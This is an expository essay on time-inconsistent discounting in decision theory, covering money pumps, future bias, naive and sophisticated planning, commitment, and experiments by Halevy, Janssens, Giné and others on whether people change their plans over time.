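The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes problems in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns well, but the series of choices serves them badly. The money pump fits this description, so it's hard to say which choice was irrational. Podgorski reports that Isaac Levi and Hedden take such a loss as a sign of irrationality only if the agent at some time controls all the choices that led to it. The 16-or-30 agent never controls both trades at once. If it had controlled both on Monday, it would have accepted the first,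 refused the second and ended up with 9. Two business partners with a shared account could lose money in the same way without either being irrational.

This defence succeeds for the agent on Tuesday, which chose the better of its remaining options. On Monday the naive agent did make a false prediction, because it expected an outcome worth 9 and got one worth 6.75. Hedden can criticise that prediction as a fault at a single time without criticising the sliding weights.

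Rizzo and Whitman make a similar distinction in reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked what would count as a sign of irrationality if predictably changing one's mind does not. They answer that a person who changes her mind may still be negotiating between her desire to indulge and her desire to wait, or learning what she must give up to follow a plan. But they grant that repeatedly making and breaking the same plan could be a failure to learn.

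When the trader charges 1 to stay away, the agent doesn't even make a false prediction. Anyone who still thinks the agent is irrational has to hold that some requirements of rationality apply across time, which Hedden denies.

Podgorski reports that Richard Pettigrew has a different doubt about the pump. Pettigrew suggests that exploitable preferences are irrational only if other preferences would have served the agent better whatever choices it faced. An agent that doesn't discount would escape the pump. But if its only choice were on Tuesday, between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday, it would take the 30, which is the worse option by the 16-or-30 agent's weights on Tuesday.

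The pump also works only if the weights slide. An agent with hyperbolic weights on Monday can't be pumped if it still uses Monday's row on Tuesday, so a critic who wants to condemn Monday's weights must show that rational weights have to slide. Ahmed defends this requirement by asking why a person's "past longevity" should affect her present concern for her future self. Podgorski replies that someone who grows more patient doesn't have to claim that it should, because her change may be permissible even if she has no particular reason for it.

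Podgorski sketches an argument that doesn't require an agent's attitudes at different times to fit together. If an agent discounts by delay on Monday, perhaps it is committed on Monday to endorsing the same attitude for Tuesday. On Monday it would then endorse two attitudes that together lose it money. The argument still needs an account of what endorsing means. It can't mean wanting to have Tuesday's weights on Tuesday, because on Monday the agent would rather use Monday's row of weights on both days. Podgorski considers the argument promising but unfinished.

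### Pain that is over

The sum V(τ) starts at τ, so it gives past events no weight. Parfit used a hospital case to show that people treat their own past pain in much the same way. In Podgorski's version, Dolores wakes on Tuesday and can't remember whether the doctors assigned her a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday, both without anaesthetic. Parfit expects most people to think she should hope she has already had the two-hour one. Philosophers call this preference future bias.

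On Sunday, with both operations still ahead, she would have preferred the single hour. On Tuesday she hopes for the two hours, although neither the dates nor the amounts of pain have changed. By the first section's definition she is not time consistent, even if she gives all future dates equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover this reversal, because it puts no condition on past dates.

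Someone who discounts the future could avoid the change only by caring more about past pain than present pain, which would be strange. Suppose her weights fall by 10% a day. On Sunday she gives Monday's pain 1/0.9² = 1.23 times as much weight as Wednesday's, and to keep the same ranking she must still do so on Tuesday, when Monday's pain is already past. *Dynamic Consistency and Regret (2016)* reports a similar result for saving and spending, in which a person's selves at different ages agree on the ideal lifetime plan only if each cares exponentially more about the past than the present.

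The hospital case is probably the best evidence for letting each moment judge by its own weights. Podgorski says it would be bizarre for Dolores to shrug on learning that the operation was still to come. If her view of Monday's pain is allowed to change once Monday is over, a defender can ask why her view of Wednesday's payment shouldn't be allowed to change as Wednesday approaches.

Critics answer that future bias may be just as arbitrary as other time preferences. Our control over the future doesn't fully justify the bias, because we also prefer future pleasures that we can't control. The fact that our present thoughts cause our later ones doesn't justify it either, since a teacher has no more reason to favour the students she influences than the teachers who influenced her. Podgorski finds no convincing justification for the bias, although he thinks people may not need one if Hume was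 right that basic preferences don't need reasons.

Tom Dougherty argues that the bias can lead a risk-averse person to a sure loss, even though nobody can choose to have a pain yesterday instead of tomorrow. Suppose that on Sunday the two operations are equally likely. Dolores can take an unpleasant-tasting pill that shortens Monday's operation by 10 minutes and lengthens Wednesday's by 10. She takes it because it narrows the gap between the worse outcome and the better one. On Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, she can take a second pill. If the operation is still to come, the pill will shorten it by 10 minutes. If it is over, the pill will cause 10 minutes of similar pain on Wednesday.

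| Pills taken | Total pain if the operation is on Monday | Total pain if the operation is on Wednesday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| First only | 110 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Both | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |

On Tuesday Dolores ignores past pain, so she considers only the 0 or 70 minutes that may lie ahead. The second pill changes this to 10 or 60, which again narrows the gap, so she takes it. She ends up with exactly as much pain as she would have had with no pills, plus two unpleasant tastes. If she had counted Monday's pain, she would have seen that the second pill widened the gap in total pain, and refused it.

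Foresight doesn't help her either. If she refuses the first pill, she will still take the second on Tuesday, and the totals will be 130 and 50 minutes. On Sunday she likes that gap even less, so she takes the first pill, provided it doesn't taste too bad.

One reply is that risk aversion is to blame, not future bias. Greene and Sullivan argue that risk aversion about pain is irrational. In standard decision theory, someone who prefers a certain hour of pain to an even chance of none or two hours must count two hours as more than twice as bad as one. But Greene and Sullivan say that twice as much pain is only twice as bad. Podgorski answers that the theory's utilities may summarise how a person chooses among risks without measuring how bad she thinks each pain is. One could also give Hedden's reply to the money pump here, since Dolores never controls both pills at once.

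Christian Tarsney's example involves time travel but doesn't rely on risk aversion. A demon has given Tim thousands of electric shocks, too many to count. If Tim accepts one more now, the demon will send instructions back in time to give him 10,000 shocks. If he refuses, the instructions will be to give him 10,005. If Tim ignores past pain, he refuses. Podgorski adds an earlier offer, which Tim accepts, to make three imminent shocks painless in return for two extra ones after the final choice. Tim then suffers 10,004 painful shocks, when he could have suffered 10,001 by rejecting the first offer and accepting the last shock. Tarsney also has a version without time travel, but it depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

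Greene and Sullivan try to find the fault in a single decision. Jack wins a dinner he can have on any night of the week. If he goes on Monday, he will wish on Tuesday that the dinner were still to come, and he will regret his choice. The same is true of every night except the last. Greene and Sullivan argue that if Jack wants to avoid regret, he must wait for the last night, even if the food will be worse by then. Podgorski replies that Jack would regret choosing a worse dinner immediately, while all the dinners were still ahead of him, and that if the dinners are equally good, choosing the last one is not absurd.

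## How an agent plans when its later self will disagree

On Monday the 16-or-30 agent wants the 30 due on Wednesday, but its Tuesday self will make the choice and take the 16. Even if each self is entitled to judge by its own weights, the Monday self must still decide what to do about a choice it won't like. Strotz began his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

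Strotz described three kinds of people in this position. A naive person doesn't notice the conflict and expects to carry out today's plan. A sophisticated person foresees what her later selves will choose, rejects any plan they would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A committed person removes the later choice, or attaches a penalty to it, so that she keeps to today's plan. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, traces the words "naive" and "sophisticated" to a 1968 paper by Robert Pollak.

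In the 16-or-30 choice, the naive agent expects the 30 but ends up with the 16. The sophisticated agent also ends up with the 16, but expects to. Its foresight can change what it gets only if it has a decision to make on Monday, such as whether to accept the first trade of a money pump. If it can commit itself on Monday, it gets the 30.

### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

Economists usually study these agents with the quasi-hyperbolic weights of the previous section, which are 1 for the present and β × δⁿ for an event n periods away. Phelps and Pollak introduced these weights in 1968, and David Laibson began using them in the 1990s. Both β and δ are above 0 and at most 1, and β multiplies the weight of every future event equally. If β is 1, the agent discounts at a constant rate. If β is lower, the agent is biased toward the present.

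These weights fail the multiplication test from the second section whenever β is below 1. The weight on an event two periods away is βδ², but multiplying the one-period weights gives βδ × βδ = β²δ². The agent's disagreements with itself are still simpler than those of a hyperbolic agent. While two adjacent dates both lie in the future, the later date gets δ times the weight of the earlier one. When the earlier date becomes the present, that ratio drops to βδ. So Monday's and Tuesday's selves agree on how to weigh Thursday against Friday, and the disagreement starts only on Thursday.

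### The film coupon

O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) uses these weights to compare naive and sophisticated agents. In one example, a person has a coupon for one film on any of the next four Saturdays. The films, in order, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She can't commit to a film in advance, so each Saturday she either goes or waits. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, she gives every later week half the weight of the present one.

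An agent without the bias (β = 1) waits for the fourth film. The table shows how the other two compare going with waiting.

| Week | Value of going now | Value of waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Value of waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 2.5 (second film) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 4 (third film) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (fourth film) | 6.5 (fourth film) |
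| 4 | 13 | no later film | no later film |

The naive agent waits in the first two weeks because it expects to hold out for the fourth film. In week 3 it gives in, since 8 now exceeds half of 13.

The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that in week 3 it would see the third film, worth 8, rather than wait. In week 2, it would value waiting for that film at only 4, so it would see the second film, worth 5. In week 1, it values waiting for the second film at only 2.5, so it immediately sees the first film, the worst of the four.

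Foresight makes matters worse because the naive agent is patient only by mistake. It expects to see the film worth 13, which it never will, and so holds out until the film worth 8. The sophisticated agent knows that if it waits, it will watch next week's film. No film here is worth twice the one before it, so it doesn't wait. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to how cooperation unravels in a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. If both expect betrayal in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

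Even by its own week 1 weights, the sophisticated agent values the naive agent's outcome at 4 and its own at 3. It can't get the better outcome because its week 2 self would take the second film.

A small change in the bias can change which film each agent sees. With β = 0.62, the fourth film is worth 8.06 in week 3, just enough to wait for, and both agents see it. With β = 0.59, it is worth only 7.67, so the naive agent sees the third film instead, while the sophisticated agent sees the first.

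Over a long enough period, even a slight bias can make a sophisticated agent lose most of the available reward. Suppose β is 0.9 and the reward starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week for 50 weeks, to about 117. Next week's reward is always worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of today's, so the sophisticated agent takes the 1 in the first week. The naive agent waits until the week before the last and gets about 107.

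### When foresight helps

The same four films give the opposite result when the agent has to do something unpleasant. Suppose she can afford every film but must spend one of the four Saturdays writing a report, and she misses that week's film. Her loss is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the week, so she should write the report in week 1. The naive agent puts it off each time, because half of next week's loss is less than all of this week's (2.5 against 3, then 4 against 5, then 6.5 against 8), and she ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated agent knows that she would put the report off in week 3 and lose 13 in week 4. In week 2 she therefore compares 5 with 6.5 and writes the report. In week 1 she can wait, because she knows she will write it a week later.

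O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in this model a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same weights. This helps when the agent is tempted to procrastinate and hurts when it is tempted to act too soon. For example, if the cost of acting starts at 1 and grows by 10% a week, and β is 0.9, the naive agent postpones until the deadline and incurs a cost of about 117, while the sophisticated agent acts in the first or second week.

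Foresight can even make an agent act sooner than it would without any bias. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday and will miss that day's sport on television. The paper is worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sport she misses is worth 3, 8 or 13, respectively. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But she gives later payoffs half weight, so on Saturday, writing the paper would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 to her, while leaving it until Sunday would be worth half of 5, or 2.5. She foresees on Friday that she would postpone on Saturday, so she writes the paper that night.

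A LessWrong post about these examples, *Getting rational now or later*, advises readers to be realistic about themselves when costs come first and idealistic when rewards do. The second half of that advice is hard to follow, because someone who knows she will give in at week 3 can't just decide to believe that she won't. Naivety also isn't always better when rewards come first. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that a large pleasure available later may be followed by an even larger cost, and a sophisticated person may avoid it by taking something harmless earlier.

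An economist's choice between the two assumptions matters because they can lead to opposite predictions. Tyson complains that sophistication became standard in applied work largely because Laibson called it standard, and that the three papers Laibson cited dealt only with the theory.

### Always planning to collect at the next step

A deadline at least saves the naive agents above. *Time Consistent Discounting*, by Lattimore and Hutter, describes an agent without one. This agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, approaching 1. The agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything later.

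At the first step, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step, it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. A constant-rate agent whose weights shrink by 10% a step would collect 3/4 at the third step and stop.

Tyson repeats a remark by Blackorby and colleagues that naive behaviour, in hindsight, generally "makes no sense from any point of view". The two-step agent is an extreme case, since all of its selves would have preferred to collect. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often discount in the same way, by searching a fixed number of moves ahead, but that this rarely seems to cause serious trouble. They suspect that most games don't reward postponement in this way.

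### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter define what a sophisticated agent should do in general by treating its successive selves as players in a game. Each self chooses the action for one step and values the whole sequence of rewards by its own row of weights. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no self could do better, by its own weights, by changing its action while the others keep to the policy. This must hold after every possible history, including those the policy would never lead to. If the game has a last step, one can find such a policy by working backwards, as in the film example.

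One of their examples shows how this agent behaves differently from one that maximises a single weighted sum. The first self gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to the first three steps. It can take a reward of 4 at once, which it values at 8. Or it can take 1 and leave the second self to choose between 3 at the second step and 1 at the second step followed by 3 at the third. Including the initial 1, the first self values these two sequences at 5 and 9. It prefers the second, but the second self has weights of 3 and 1 on the last two steps, so it values the 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, and takes the 3. The first self foresees this and takes the 4.

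If the tempting 3 is reduced to a 1, the second self will hold out for the later reward, so the first self moves on and gets its 9. Reducing a reward further along has made the first self willing to go on. An agent that maximised one weighted sum would never respond like this, whatever its weights. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of cases to prove that sophisticated planning isn't ordinary maximisation with a different discount curve.

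They also prove that at least one equilibrium policy always exists if rewards meet the second section's limits and the agent has finitely many actions and observations. They cut the game off after N steps, work backwards to find an equilibrium policy, and repeat this for ever larger N. Because there are finitely many actions at each step, some sequence of these policies agrees over longer and longer stretches and so converges to a single policy for the endless game. This policy is also an equilibrium. If some self could gain by departing from it, that self could also gain in a game with a distant enough cut-off, because rewards beyond the cut-off hardly count, and the equilibrium found for that game rules this out.

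### Choosing among several equilibria

The two-step agent has exactly two equilibrium policies. In the first, every self at an odd-numbered step would collect and every self at an even-numbered step would wait. The second is the reverse. Both are stable because each self does better to wait for the slightly larger reward if the next self will collect, and to collect now if it won't, since anything after the next step has no weight. The first policy yields 1/2 at the first step, and the second yields 2/3 at the second step.

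Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the two equilibria, since it moves first, and that it would choose the 2/3. But at the second step, the second self would rather switch to the other policy, under which it waits and the third self collects 3/4. If the first self may choose the equilibrium, it's hard to see why the second may not. The third self would then switch back, and the agent would again postpone forever.

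A deadline would remove the ambiguity. The last self would collect, the one before it would wait, and earlier selves would continue to alternate. However distant the deadline, the agent would therefore collect at the first step if the number of steps were odd and at the second if it were even.

The equilibrium is unique if no self is ever indifferent between two policies, and having several equilibria is harmless if all the selves agree on their value. Neither condition is guaranteed. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the selves would choose one equilibrium "surprisingly understudied" and take it as another reason to use consistent weights.

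Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015) give a partial answer in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, which studies agents deciding when to stop something in continuous time. They start from the agent's existing behaviour and work out the best choice at each date if all later selves were to behave that way. They then replace the old behaviour with the new and repeat until nothing changes. The equilibrium an agent reaches can depend on the habits it started with.

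In their example, the pain of quitting smoking grows by about 65% a year, and a smoker who never quits suffers it at her death. With weights of 1/(1 + delay in years), quitting in a year always seems least painful, at 1.65/2 = 82% of the pain of quitting now, so the naive smoker always plans to quit next year and never does. If she assumes that her later selves will keep putting it off, she has to compare quitting today with a painful death. With ten years to live, the death seems more than 13 times as bad, and she quits at once. She would rather carry on smoking only in about the last two and a half years of her life. A second round of reasoning doesn't change her choices, so this is an equilibrium.

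The method wouldn't help the two-step agent. It should collect now if its later selves always wait, and wait if they always collect, so repeating the reasoning just alternates between the two answers. The convergence result doesn't apply here because Huang and Nguyen-Huu assume that impatience decreases with delay, whereas the two-step agent doesn't mind waiting one step and gives no weight to a reward two steps away.

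### Spending from a fixed stock

Strotz had looked for the sophisticated plan in a different problem, in which a consumer spreads a fixed stock of wealth over time. He concluded that she should replace her true discount curve with a constant-rate curve that falls as fast as the true one does at the present moment. Tyson, citing Pollak, reports that economists soon found this analysis defective. The flaw seems to be that Strotz let each self rearrange spending only within its own brief interval, without letting it decide how much to leave for later selves.

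Strotz worked in continuous time, but three periods are enough to show the difference. Suppose the agent has 12 to spend, β is 1/2, δ is 1, and utility is the logarithm of spending, so that each self divides what it has in proportion to its weights. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, the naive agent spends 6 now and plans to spend 3 in each later period. In the second period, its weights on the remaining periods are 1 and 1/2, so it spends 4 and leaves 2 for the third.

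The sophisticated agent also spends 6, 4 and 2. It knows that the second self will spend two-thirds of what the first self leaves, whatever the amount, so foresight gives it no reason to leave more or less. Strotz's rule would use the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which lead to spending of about 6.9, 3.4 and 1.7. The later self would stick to that plan too, but by the first self's true weights it is worse than 6, 4 and 2, so it isn't the best plan the agent would follow. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, naive and sophisticated choices can also coincide when utility isn't logarithmic.

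Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari found a further difficulty in 1973. When the agent can spend any amount, working backwards may not produce a plan. Suppose the second self will save for the third only if it inherits more than 6, and will otherwise spend everything. The first self wants the second to save, but also wants to leave as little as possible. Leaving 6.1 is better than leaving 6.2, and 6.01 is better still, but if the first self leaves exactly 6, the second saves nothing, so there is no best amount. Peleg and Yaari looked instead for a Nash equilibrium between the selves, in which each one's spending is best given what the others do. The difficulty can't arise in Lattimore and Hutter's setting, because an agent with finitely many actions always has a best one. For example, if the consumer has to spend in whole pence, she leaves 6.01.

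### Commitment and rewriting the curve

An agent that can commit itself avoids these calculations. On Monday the 16-or-30 agent could arrange to pay a fine if it takes the 16. On Tuesday it values the two payments at 16 and 15, so any fine above 1 makes it wait, and it never has to pay. By Monday's weights, the arrangement raises the value of what it will receive from 8 to 10. The sophisticated filmgoer would also commit herself in week 1 to the fourth film if she could. A naive filmgoer would see no reason to pay for such a commitment, because she expects to wait for the fourth film anyway.

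Strotz saw commitment in Christmas savings clubs, in joining the army and in his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it over nine. He thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and because they value keeping their options open.

With a fine or a contract, the later self still wants to break the plan. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an agent that can change its own weights, so that the later self no longer wants to. It replaces 1/(1 + delay) with

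1/(1 + delay + m),

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. If the agent does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, so it still values the payments at 8 and 10 and waits, like the agent in the first section that kept Monday's row for good. Each day that passes reduces the delay by one and raises m by one, so the weight on a given date never changes. The rewrite has turned a sliding curve into a fixed one.

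The result depends on when the agent does this. If it waits until Tuesday, m starts from 0 that day, and the agent fixes a curve on which 16 beats 15.

In the LessWrong post *A hypothesis concerning discounting* (2012), abramdemski observes that such an agent will discount less and less steeply for the rest of its life. On the day of the rewrite, delaying a present reward by one day halves its value. Nine days later, the same delay leaves 10/11 of the value, or 91%, and 99 days after the rewrite it leaves 99%. Like the agent with power discounting in the second section, this agent grows more patient without breaking any plans.

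The post also describes the opposite solution, in which the present self accepts the preferences of the later ones. An agent that expects always to halve the value of anything a day away can halve it again for each further day, giving weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. On Monday the 16 is then worth 8 and the 30 is worth 7.5, so the agent plans to take the 16, and does. The post connects this attitude with advice to "live in the present". This solution is also close to Strotz's rule. Strotz believed that most people are born with discount curves that fall steeply at first, and that their parents teach them to discount at a constant rate.

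As Miller and Yampolskiy say, an agent by definition can't be content with a later choice that its present weights oppose. To accept its later preferences, it must therefore change its present ones. Measured by its original Monday weights, acceptance gets the agent 8, while a rewrite would get it 10. An agent using those weights would choose acceptance only if it couldn't bind its later selves, and abramdemski says people settle for acceptance because binding their later selves is difficult.

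Consistency doesn't determine which constant rate the agent should accept. Strotz asked why the right one should be the rate at which the true curve falls today, and abramdemski suspects that people could settle at almost any rate, depending on influences unrelated to consistency. The 16-or-30 agent would carry out its plan under any constant daily factor, taking the 30 if the factor is above 16/30 and the 16 if it is lower.

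## What experiments show about the two dates

We can read the weights of the agents in the previous sections from a table, but researchers who study people see only their choices. Most experiments have collected those choices on a single day, so they can test stationarity but not time consistency, as the three agents from the first section show.

On Monday the hyperbolic agent and the agent that always uses Monday's row make the same choices. Both take 16 today over 30 tomorrow, but prefer the 30 if both payments come a day later. On Tuesday the hyperbolic agent changes its plan, while the other agent keeps to it. The agent that uses a factor of 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 afterwards shows no such reversal on Monday, but changes its plan on Tuesday.

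To find this out, a researcher has to return on Tuesday and offer the same dated payments again. With four weeks between visits and payments a week apart, three comparisons are possible:

| Choices to compare | What stays the same | Condition tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now or next week, and in four weeks or five, both asked today | Evaluation time | Stationarity |
| Weeks 4 and 5, asked today and again in week 4 | Event times | Time consistency |
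| Now or next week, asked today and again in week 4 | Delays | Time invariance |

### Halevy's students

Halevy made all three comparisons in 2010 with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He used weekly tutorials that they had to attend, so collecting a later payment took no extra effort. On each line of a list, a student chose between $100 and a sum paid a week later, which rose down the list from $99 to $110 in $1 steps. The line where she switched to the later payment showed how much she wanted for waiting a week. In week 0 she filled in one list for payments in weeks 0 and 1 and another for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4 she filled in the second list again, without seeing her earlier answers. She also answered the same questions about $10, in 10-cent steps.

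The students chose between real payments. A die roll determined which line counted, and a coin toss determined whether the week 0 or week 4 answers set the payments in weeks 4 and 5. In each class of about 30, four students received payments from the $100 lists and the rest from the $10 lists.

Of the 149 students who started, 130 completed the second part. Halevy left out ten who switched back and forth within a list and three who always chose the later payment, even when it was smaller. On the $100 lists, 56 of the remaining 117 students were time consistent (48%), 66 were stationary (56%) and 53 were time invariant (45%).

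A student shows a static reversal if she treats the near and far pairs differently on the same day. Of the 51 students who did, 15 kept to their plans. Of the 61 students who changed their plans, 25 (41%) had shown no static reversal, so a one-day experiment would have missed them.

Since any two of the conditions imply the third, the students fall into five groups:

| Conditions satisfied | Students | Weights that would produce this |
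| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 41 | A constant rate |
| Time consistency only | 15 | Fixed-date weights with a changing rate |
| Time invariance only | 12 | Sliding weights without a constant rate |
| Stationarity only | 25 | A constant rate on each day, but a different one in week 4 |
| None | 24 | Weights that change shape between the two days |

The hyperbolic agent belongs in the third row and is more impatient about the near payments, but only 3 of the 12 students in that row showed this pattern. Some of the 24 students in the last row may also discount hyperbolically but have given one careless answer. Halevy allowed for small slips by counting answers within $1 of each other as equal. This raised the number of consistent students to 70, but still only 3 students in the third row showed the hyperbolic pattern.

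The first row fits a constant discount rate and the second fits fixed-date weights, while the students who changed their plans behaved as if they judged at each moment by that moment's weights. But we can't tell from these counts which of the three views is right about rationality. A defender of the constant rate can say that the 76 students outside the first row made mistakes, and someone who thinks people may judge by each moment's weights can say that the 61 who changed their plans did nothing wrong.

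Halevy suggests two reasons why students in the second row might have kept to their plans. A student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter may want the $100 now, but be willing to wait an extra week once the experimenter has proved reliable for four weeks. Another may expect to skip more tutorials towards the end of term, and so be less willing to wait then. Both are examples of the changing risks described in the fourth section, and a student who foresees the risk correctly has no reason to revise her choice.

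The coin toss could have made students look more consistent than they were, because they could avoid its risk by giving the same answer twice. In 2013 Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 students. He didn't tell them in advance that they would choose again, and he based payments for the later dates only on their second choices. The shares were similar, with 42% consistent, 58% stationary and 47% time invariant.

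### Money running short

In 2010 the students wanted $103.68 on average in place of $100 now if they had to wait a week. Four weeks later they wanted $104.92. This difference is statistically significant, so on average they were not time invariant. One possible reason is that some had run out of cash. On at least one of the lists with an immediate $100, 25 students took the immediate payment on every line, and only 4 of these students were time invariant. Without this group, the share of consistent students rises to 55%. (Changing utility is another possible reason, and Webb cites growing evidence that people's utility for money changes over time.)

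Janssens, Kramer and Swart, in *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, made the same three comparisons with 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria. Each person divided ten vouchers between two dates a month apart. A voucher was worth 200 naira on the later date and between 100 and 200 on the earlier one, and ten vouchers at full value were worth about three days' pay. In April 2012 people divided vouchers between the next day and a month later, and between dates two and three months away. Two months later the interviewers returned unexpectedly, showed people how they had divided the vouchers for those later dates and let them change the division.

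| | Canada, 2010 | Canada, 2013 | Nigeria, 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 117 | 59 | 240 |
| Time consistent | 48% | 42% | 56% |
| Stationary | 56% | 58% | 57% |
| Static reversals without a change of plan | 15 of 51 | 3 of 25 | 46 of 104 |
| Changes of plan without a static reversal | 25 of 61 | 12 of 34 | 47 of 105 |

The Nigerian results are close to Halevy's, although the participants and methods differed. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people will favour the sooner date more in the near pair and later move vouchers to the sooner date. Only about 10% of the Nigerian participants did both.

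Janssens and colleagues show how a shortage of money can cause either kind of reversal. Suppose a farmer who can't borrow expects to be short of money in two months. In April she puts more vouchers on the earlier of two distant dates than on the earlier of two near dates, which violates stationarity, but in June she still wants to keep to her plan. If the shortage takes her by surprise, she treats both pairs alike in April and changes her plan in June. She could discount utility at a constant rate in both cases, because the shortage changes what the money is worth to her and not her discount weights.

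The data partly support this explanation. Among people who had little access to credit and had lost more than 80% of their wealth between the two visits, 47% moved vouchers to the sooner date without having shown the matching static reversal. Among everyone else, 18% did. The evidence for shortages that people foresaw was weaker, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Cash shortages don't explain every change of plan. After setting aside the 25 students who seemed short of cash, Halevy still found 15 who were stationary in week 0 and changed their plans in week 4. He also notes that Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) found no evidence of hyperbolic discounting in a longitudinal study.

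### Visits on random days

In *Revising Commitments*, Giné, Goldberg and colleagues varied the evaluation time more directly. They asked married couples on tobacco farms in Malawi to divide money worth roughly a month's wages between a payment 61 days away and one 91 days away. They then revisited 661 people, each on a random day between about two weeks and two days before the first payment, and let them revise the division.

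Of these people, 34% moved money to the sooner date, 31% moved it to the later date and the rest made no change. The average shift towards the sooner date was only 61 kwacha, or about 40 US cents. If present bias were the main reason for revising, far more people should have moved money to the sooner date than to the later one.

But two patterns suggest it played some part. People moved more money to the sooner date if they had shown present bias in their first set of choices, and if the visit came six days or less before the first payment. The link with earlier present bias was concentrated among people who didn't expect their need for money to change. Giné and colleagues found no sign that pressure from spouses or relatives mattered, and little sign that unexpected events or poor financial knowledge did.

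Because the day of the visit was random, the difference between early and late visits is probably the best field evidence here for weights that slide. It doesn't quite fit the quasi-hyperbolic weights of the previous section, under which the whole disagreement arises on the day of the first payment. The interviewers always came before that day, so both payments were still in the future and β should have cancelled out. These weights can explain the result only if we count the next few days as part of the present. Hyperbolic weights don't need that assumption because they change gradually.

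### Work instead of money

Payments may be a poor way to measure discounting, because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. As the third section explained, someone who can save and borrow should choose between payments by the interest rate, however impatient she is. Work has to be done on the date it is assigned to, so several researchers have asked people to divide tasks between dates instead.

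In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) studied choices about both effort and money. In the published version, people showed very limited inconsistency about money but considerably more present bias about effort. This supports the view that people's weights slide, at least for unpleasant tasks.

Halevy doubts that the comparison is fair. People made their advance choices about effort in a laboratory and their later ones online, so the setting changed along with the date. In a follow-up with different groups of people, the change in effort choices was significant only when postponing tasks added a lot of extra work.

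Experiments that use a lottery to decide which choice counts may also underestimate present bias. If a later choice has only some chance of taking effect, the benefit of avoiding work today is immediate but not certain. In an experiment by Reddinger (2025), workers divided 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and again when the work was about to start. Reddinger found far more present bias when the choice was certain to take effect.

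### What people may have learned in between

All these studies compare a plan with a later choice, and people may have learned something relevant in the meantime. Strack and Taubinsky (2021) show how much this weakens the evidence in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*.

One of their examples is the experiment by Read and van Leeuwen from the first section, in which office workers chose a snack a week ahead. When the day came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. About 50% picked a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did on the day. This looks like a clear case of present bias.

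But suppose that on the day a worker has a 20% chance of feeling so full that she would enjoy the healthy snack more, by 5 units of utility. Otherwise she would enjoy the unhealthy one more, by 1 unit. A week ahead, the expected gain from choosing the healthy snack when she is full (0.2 × 5 = 1) is larger than the expected gain from choosing the unhealthy one when she isn't (0.8 × 1 = 0.8), so she orders the healthy one. On the day, there is an 80% chance that she will switch to the unhealthy one. She doesn't discount at all, and by the second section's definition she hasn't broken a plan, any more than someone who takes the bus because it's raining. If she would enjoy the healthy snack more by only 4 units when full, she is indifferent a week ahead. Half of such workers might then order each snack, and on the day 20% would choose the healthy one, as in the experiment.

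Strack and Taubinsky prove a result for options on a scale, such as the number of tasks to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If researchers know her full ranking in advance, her later choices can rule out consistency only if, for some pair of options, she prefers one in advance and *always* prefers the other later. If she sometimes keeps her original ranking, her choices could still be consistent, because they don't reveal how strongly she feels and we can suppose that she feels most strongly on those occasions. Strack and Taubinsky say that researchers rarely observe such complete reversals.

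The same problem affects estimates of β, the factor that measures present bias. In another example, a person divides a task equally between two days when she plans it. When the first day arrives, she does 45% of it on average, with some variation. These figures are roughly in line with the data from Augenblick and colleagues. The estimate of β depends on what she learned in between and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant:

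| What she learns before starting | β if the cost of effort grows with its square | β if it grows with its cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How hard the work will be on both days | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard it will be on the first day only | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard it will be on the second day only | 0.93 | 1.11 |

The table assumes that the difficulty of one day's work is unrelated to the difficulty of the other's. If the two are related, the estimates range from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future. The usual method of estimating β corresponds to the first row.

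None of this makes the consistent explanation likely. In the snack example, it requires that a minority of workers crave healthy food much more strongly than the majority crave unhealthy food. To test that, researchers would need to measure how strong these cravings are. Strack and Taubinsky say they can do so if the experiment includes something whose value to people doesn't change between the two evaluations, such as money in the distant future.

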